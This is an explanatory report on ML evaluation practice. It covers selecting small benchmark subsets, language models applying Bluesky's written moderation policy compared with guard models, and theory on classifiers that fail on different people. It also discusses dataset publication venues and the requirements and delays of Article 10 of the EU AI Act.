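Testing on many datasets makes a ranking depend less on the quirks of any one, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) asked whether a few well-chosen datasets could reproduce the ranking from a large suite. They described each dataset by a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the models being compared, such as summary statistics of its contents. One of their methods, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset whose numbers are farthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. If five datasets lay on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, it would choose 10, then 0, then 2.

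Gusev and Zaytsev tested their methods on three suites. For each subset size they ran 200 trials, each with a random 80% of the datasets available, and compared the resulting model ranking with the full suite's. The table gives the average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets. The last column gives the number of datasets a typical successful method needed for the low end of ρ's 95% interval to reach at least 0.90.

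| Suite | Datasets | Models | ρ, random choice | ρ, farthest-first | Datasets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 11 |
| Text embedding | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 12 |
| Recommendation | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 | more than 20 |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.95 from only five time-series datasets is an average for the best method, so being fairly sure of a good match requires more datasets. Random choice also did well on the first two suites, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from using several datasets, however they are chosen. For recommendation, the numbers that describe the datasets are apparently little help in predicting which models do well on them, and choosing datasets carefully ranked the models no better than choosing at random.

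A subset can preserve the overall order of the models but misidentify the best one, which is the model a buyer cares about most. For the text models, Gusev and Zaytsev report the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the subset ranks the suite's best model first and 0.5 when it ranks that model second. It averaged 0.64 for random subsets and 0.44 for farthest-first subsets, but varied widely between trials.

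These experiments also test subsets only against the full suite. If the suite's datasets all come from the web, a subset will reproduce a ranking for web data. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital would do better with a suite of practical tasks. If everyone adopted the same five datasets because they reproduce a suite's ranking, the field would be as concentrated on a few datasets as before.

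### General models with a written policy

A company can give a general-purpose language model its written policy along with each message and ask whether the message breaks the policy, instead of training a classifier on a benchmark. This addresses the mismatch between a dataset's definition of harm and the company's, and the company can change the policy without labelling new training examples.

Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy, about 3,000 words of definitions, principles and detailed rules. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the detailed rules came from Hive, whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. The table shows results on the random posts. It lists each of the two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, below the general model the researchers compared it with.

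| System | Unsafe posts caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 41 |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 30% | 44 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 50% | 16% | 24 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own definitions | 42% | 9% | 14 |
| Mistral | 88% | 22% | 35 |
| Shieldstral | 96% | 7% | 13 |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 22 |

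There were so few unsafe posts that Gemini's lead over Gemma could be chance. But chance can't easily explain the guard models' weakness, which consists mostly of false alarms on hundreds of safe posts. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts and Mistral 10%. Llama Guard was trained to check conversations with AI systems, so social media posts are an unfair test of how well it does that job, but the results are relevant to anyone who wants to use it on such posts. Shieldstral was designed to follow whatever policy its user writes, and *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 91.3 on its makers' own test of that ability.

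The comparison with Bluesky's system is less clear, because none of the people who labelled the posts was an expert moderator and Bluesky may prefer missing violations to removing harmless posts. Still, the researchers agreed that the few random posts it flagged were all unsafe, and it missed most of the others they considered unsafe.

The policy has to be detailed. Models given only the labels' names and definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving the models past decisions instead of rules worked about as well for Gemini (59 against 60), but cost 2.7 times as much.

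Showing a model past decisions can also make it stricter without making it more accurate. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that read rules and examples in ordinary language but return only a choice or a probability. On five moderation benchmarks, they compared each model's results with and without the most similar past cases, keeping the list of possible answers the same. With those cases, Jev generally became better at telling violations from acceptable content, while Laya often only changed how much it flagged. In several settings, Jev's confidence helped decide which cases to send to a person, but Laya's was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

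A company without a written policy could ask an AI agent to draft one. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a short description written by a person, searches the web, and turns what it finds into rules. In several areas of harm, models that used these rules did about as well as models that used rules written by experts. But one of the two tests was the OpenAI Moderation set, so part of this result shows agreement with that dataset's labels, and a bank may define harm differently.

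Cost matters more to a large platform than to a bank. Using Gemini to judge the benchmark's 4,000 posts by the full policy cost about $49. At that rate, it would cost about $14 million to judge the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected from Bluesky in ten months, and about $1,200 to judge 100,000 bank messages.

Written policies leave room for interpretation too. When Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen3.5, disagreed about a post, two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better. Their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models usually made the same decision, but models that usually agree may also share mistakes. If many companies use one general model to apply their policies, they will depend on that model as they once depended on a dataset.

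A company that gives a model a written policy still needs labelled cases to find out how well the model applies it. Researchers will probably use the same few public tests for this too. Majumdar and colleagues released their benchmark in September 2026, and by October Mazzoni and Failla had made it one of their five benchmarks.

### Training classifiers to fail on different cases

Companies that share a single dataset might still train classifiers that don't all fail the same person. Cohen and colleagues studied this problem mathematically in November 2026. In their setting, a training method receives one random sample from the target population and produces k classifiers, one for each company. Each has to be accurate, and the chance that all k are wrong about any given person should be small.

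Their main theorem concerns methods whose verdicts depend much more on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in training, than on the particular sample. Suppose somebody trains twice with the same seed on two different samples. The method is "pointwise replicable" with parameter ρ if, for any given person, the two classifiers give the same verdict with probability at least 1 − ρ. (This ρ has nothing to do with rank correlation.) Let q be the chance that a single training run gets the person wrong, and suppose that q is below one half. If the k companies train on one shared sample with separate seeds, then

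P(all k are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the samples they might have drawn.

Fresh seeds can protect people almost as well as fresh data would, as long as the shared sample is representative. Each seed has a usual verdict on a person across samples. If the method is wrong about that person a share q of the time, at most a share 2q of the seeds are wrong more often than not. On a representative sample, few of the other seeds depart from their usual verdict, so a new run is wrong with probability at most 2q + √ρ. The companies draw their seeds independently, so the probability that they are all wrong about the person is at most the product of these bounds.

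With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three companies, the bound is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But it holds for only 90% of samples, and the theorem gives no bound for the rest. With three independent samples, the joint failure rate would be 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

Replicable training also needs a lot of data. The required sample grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ is 1%, whereas giving three companies separate samples only triples the data. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless a replicable method is wanted for some other reason. They also cite an earlier result that, in theory, two classifiers trained on separate halves of a fixed dataset can fail together less often than one classifier trained on all of it and used twice, although each is likely to be less accurate by itself.

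No training method can make up for people who are missing from the data. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some problems, reducing the joint failure rate to γ requires a sample that grows in proportion to log(1/γ). If a group makes up one in a thousand people, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200.

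The results are proofs and have not been tested on real data. They assume that the sample comes from the target population and that every case has one fixed correct label. A public benchmark may satisfy neither assumption. If it leaves out a group by design, or its annotators consistently mislabel some cases, new seeds will not help. Sharing pretrained weights can also make it more likely that every company misjudges the same person. Suppose half of the available pretrained models lead to a 2% chance of misjudging a certain person, and the other half to a 38% chance. If three companies each pick a model independently at random, all three will misjudge that person 0.8% of the time. If they share one randomly picked model, all three will do so 2.7% of the time.

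### Publication venues and funding

Better datasets might reduce concentration on a few benchmarks if researchers had more reason to build them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and a journal for data-centred research now offers another outlet. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), the NeurIPS track began to require a valid licence in 2022, disclosure of any use of language models in 2023, and machine-readable metadata in 2025.

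Researchers largely complied with the last rule. *Croissant Baker* (2026) retrieved metadata in the standard Croissant format for 426 of the 497 papers (85.7%) that the track accepted in 2025. Of the other 71, 69 had no public link to a dataset, so papers with a link almost always had the metadata. This metadata makes it easier to record provenance, but a dataset with complete metadata can still be unsuitable.

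There seems to be no good evidence that these venues changed which datasets people use. Such evidence would be hard to get because, as *Benchmark of Benchmarks* points out, there is no central record of which benchmarks researchers run. Citations are a poor substitute. Cohen and Marcireau found that most yearly citations to neuromorphic datasets came from large review papers, which may not have used the data. Measured concentration in that field kept rising until 2025, though most of its researchers may never have considered publishing at NeurIPS.

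Longjohn and colleagues recommend giving every dataset a permanent identifier and a version number, and asking researchers to cite the dataset as well as the paper that introduced it. Their example is Iris, a small set of flower measurements. Several versions with different measurements circulated for years, so published scores on "Iris" aren't always comparable. Exact citations would also let a funder see whether researchers use the datasets it paid for, which isn't guaranteed. A real test of a venue or grant programme would compare the change in concentration after it began with the trend in similar fields without one.

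### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require developers of high-risk AI systems to show that their data suit the intended use. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text of the AI Act as of July 2026, training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. Developers must do their best to make the data complete and correct. They must also examine where the data came from, look for biases and identify gaps.

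These rules don't forbid public benchmarks, and a developer may combine datasets to comply. But a developer who had only ImageNet-style web pictures, or X-rays from two American hospitals, would struggle to argue that those images represent patients in a Polish clinic. The article sets no minimum sample size or numerical test for "sufficiently representative". Technical standards were supposed to supply such details, but they are late.

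That delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, delays Article 10 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, it delays the article until 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

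Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using a 2027 X-ray classifier trained on unrepresentative data. A bank's credit-scoring model counts as high-risk, but its chatbot's filter probably doesn't, so the bank will still have to decide for itself how much testing the filter needs.
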